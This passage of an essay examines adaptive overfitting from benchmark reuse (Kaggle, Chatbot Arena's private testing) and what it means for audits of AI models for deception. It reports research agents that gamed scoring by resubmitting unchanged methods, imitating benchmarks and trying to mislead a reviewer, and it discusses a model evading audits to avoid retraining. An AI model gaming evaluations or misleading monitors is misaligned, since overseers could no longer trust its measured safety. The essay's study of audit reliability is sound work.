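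The other explanation is that researchers try only a narrow range of models. Most were trained with similar methods on the same data, and on CIFAR-10 many of them made the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops this explanation. For example, suppose 100 models are all truly 80% accurate and a researcher picks the highest scorer on 10,000 images. If their scores vary independently, the winner's score is about 1 point too high on average. If the models fail on mostly the same images, so that their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's score is about 0.3 points too high.

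The second explanation is only partly reassuring for audits. A developer's successive models are probably similar too, which reduces the effect of noise. But if they all have the same flaw and the audit can't detect it, auditing more of them won't reveal it.

### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle randomly splits its test data into public and private parts, which allows a comparison that the image study lacked. Participants see scores only on the public part, so any gap between a submission's public and private scores comes from overfitting or chance. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

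Of the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy, the busiest drew 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were nearly identical. Across all 34, a higher public score generally came with an equal gain in private score. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four busiest, the largest differences between public and private scores were about 1 percentage point, and one of those was the opposite of overfitting, with private scores higher than public ones.

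Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, but each had an unusual test set. One hadn't split its data properly at random. Another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. The other three had public or private sets of 90 to 209 examples. From these results, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

They did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the competitions they examined closely. These gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first. Overfitting would produce this order, but selecting the highest public scores also favours lucky submissions, even if nobody adapts to the test. With hundreds of thousands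 of test examples, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

Choosing the best of 35,247 submissions takes up to 15.1 bits, but that competition had 249,344 public test examples, so there was little noise to exploit. If all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the winner's score would have been only about 0.4 points too high. A deliberate attack of the kind Blum and Hardt describe could have had a much larger effect. With the same number of random guesses, it would have raised the apparent accuracy on a yes/no task of that size from 50% to about 58%. The participants had enough feedback to overfit seriously, but they apparently worked on building better models instead.

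*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by how little harm the reuse had done. Results from automated searches are more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of the searches over training settings it examined, and some harm in the rest. It also cites theoretical work showing that reuse does less damage when there are many possible labels, and an audit for deception has only two, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet.

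### Private testing on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads two anonymous models' answers and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. In their main experiment on this practice, they submitted their own models. Two identical copies of one model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

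They also simulated the gain from submitting many versions. The summary of their findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20. These figures are inconsistent, because more versions can't produce a smaller gain in the same simulation.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread of ratings that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

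Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a distortion. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, distinguishes luck in the votes from real differences between versions. The 17-point gap between the two identical copies was due only to luck, and it was not unusual, since their ratings had error margins of about 21 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes, going by Arena's estimate, it would be about 10 points too high. New votes after release would remove this error.

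A real difference between versions would remain, and Arena regards helping companies find their best version as part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if the company wants to maximize users' votes. This reasoning is weaker for an audit, because a version can score cleaner on every repetition just by being better at avoiding what the audit detects.

Choosing one of 27 versions takes at most 4.8 bits, but this count leaves out what a company learns from the tests. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, their share of the leaderboard's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also found that raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not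 carry over to human votes.

Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every result, without allowing withdrawals, and to set a stated limit on how many private versions each company can test, for example three at a time. Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the leaderboard would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The new votes would correct for luck, but publishing every result would also show outsiders how much selection had taken place.

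### Automated researchers with ten targets

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reports an experiment in which AI agents carried out the selection themselves. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking.

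Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the method ran for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the results where all five agents could read them. The agents never saw the test questions. By the end, the best methods had closed 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

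The paper counts 1,601 methods in all. Picking a single winner from that many would take at most log₂ 1,601, or 10.6 bits. But the researchers picked a winner for each problem, from between 44 and 221 candidates, which takes at most 5.5 to 7.8 bits each time. Added up over the ten problems, the limit is about 73 bits. (The candidates for the separate problems sum to 1,660, slightly more than the stated total.)

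Even this leaves out most of the feedback. Each agent could read all the earlier scores and build on the code that scored best. If each benchmark result took 8 bits, 160 methods with four results each would return about 5,000 bits. These scores therefore guided the search heavily, and the number of candidates is a poor measure of how far the agents could have adapted to the benchmarks.

A monitoring system later flagged 39 of the agents' methods (2.4%) as cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to benefit from noise in the scoring. In 10 it had built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases overlap). Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

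Resubmitting an unchanged model selects only on noise. If the score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five identical runs would score 2.3 points too high on average. Trying different methods in good faith also creates this bias. With the same noise, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare the agents' best results with ideas from human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas.

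The 2.4% also includes only the cases the monitoring caught. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, confirmed suspected cases, so the monitor and the agents might overlook the same tricks. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The checks on the winning methods are better evidence than the benchmark scores. Each of the ten problems had one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they treat them as validation sets and rely for the final test on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations and grades its behaviour. On Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every problem and conversation length. They also worked when the researchers applied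 them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Guided search against several benchmarks produced improvements that mostly held up elsewhere, but in a further test, optimizing against a single benchmark did not. Using several different measures seems to have made real improvement easier than satisfying each measure separately, at least for small models whose faults were already easy to measure. All the scores came from the models' outputs, so the experiment didn't test optimizing against a probe or a feature inventory.

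### Developers' audits of their own models

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a developer's real work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

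Choosing one of 50 takes at most 5.6 bits. This time, though, the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so a good Petri result at the end was no longer an independent check. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether an experiment used the audit as a final test or as a training target.

Interpretability audits raise the same question. Anthropic disclosed that it had tried such methods on Claude Opus 4.6, but to count the selection, an outsider would also need to know how many checkpoints (saved versions of the model) the auditors examined and what the developer changed in response. Where a developer doesn't publish those numbers, nobody outside can count the selection. Suppose a system card reports that a probe found no sign of deception in the released model. The same sentence could follow any of these histories:

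| Before release | Limit on the bits used in the choice |
| --- | --- |
| The developer took one reading and would have released the model and published the result either way | 0 |
| The developer picked the cleanest of 8 checkpoints | 3 |
| The developer picked the cleanest of 64 checkpoints | 6 |
| The developer changed the training data after each of 8 readings | None from the number of checkpoints |

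The number of checkpoints can also overstate the amount of selection. Eight checkpoints from the end of one training run may be nearly identical, so picking the cleanest changes little compared with picking from eight models trained in separate runs.

How the readings are used matters as much as how many there are. Under OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, the readings are meant to help OpenAI's researchers debug training, so they can't also serve as an untouched final test. A signal is held out only if nobody has used it to choose a model, a dataset or a time to stop training. Chen and colleagues state which benchmark the agents optimized, which one the researchers used to choose among the winners, and that they selected nothing on Petri in the main experiment. A system card could state in a few lines whether and how each interpretability method was used for selection.

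Even the developer may not have an accurate count, since a signal can get into training by accident. A claim that a signal was held out is therefore more credible if the developer also explains how it kept the signal separate.

### Known labels and hidden properties

All of these studies could measure overfitting because someone had the right answers. Kaggle holds the private labels, and a person can check an ImageNet label by looking at the picture. Nobody has comparable labels for which models are secretly deceptive.

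An auditor could copy Kaggle's method by dividing the test prompts at random and showing the developer results from only one half. If a model looked much cleaner on that half, the developer had probably adapted to those prompts. But both halves would use the same probe, so a model with problems the probe can't detect would look equally clean on both, and the comparison would show no overfitting.

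Audits also differ in the amount of data available. Roelofs and colleagues' minimum of 10,000 refers to test examples with known labels. An auditor can easily collect 10,000 transcripts from one model, but together they count as a single case when the question is whether that model is deceptive.

The image classifiers in these studies also could not try to improve their own scores, but a capable model with the goal of avoiding retraining could look for ways to pass an audit. Kaggle competitors wanted to win, and the private test gave them a reason to avoid overfitting, because a submission that fitted only the public answers would lose. A developer whose audit has no private answers faces no such penalty.

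The ImageNet result may be the more worrying one for auditors. Years of selection did little visible harm, but even the best model scored more than 10 points lower on a slightly different set of images. By analogy, an audit might remain reliable through heavy reuse and still fail when a new training method changes how models represent deception. The ImageNet researchers could see the drop as soon as they labelled the new images, whereas an audit for a hidden property could keep returning clean results after it had failed.
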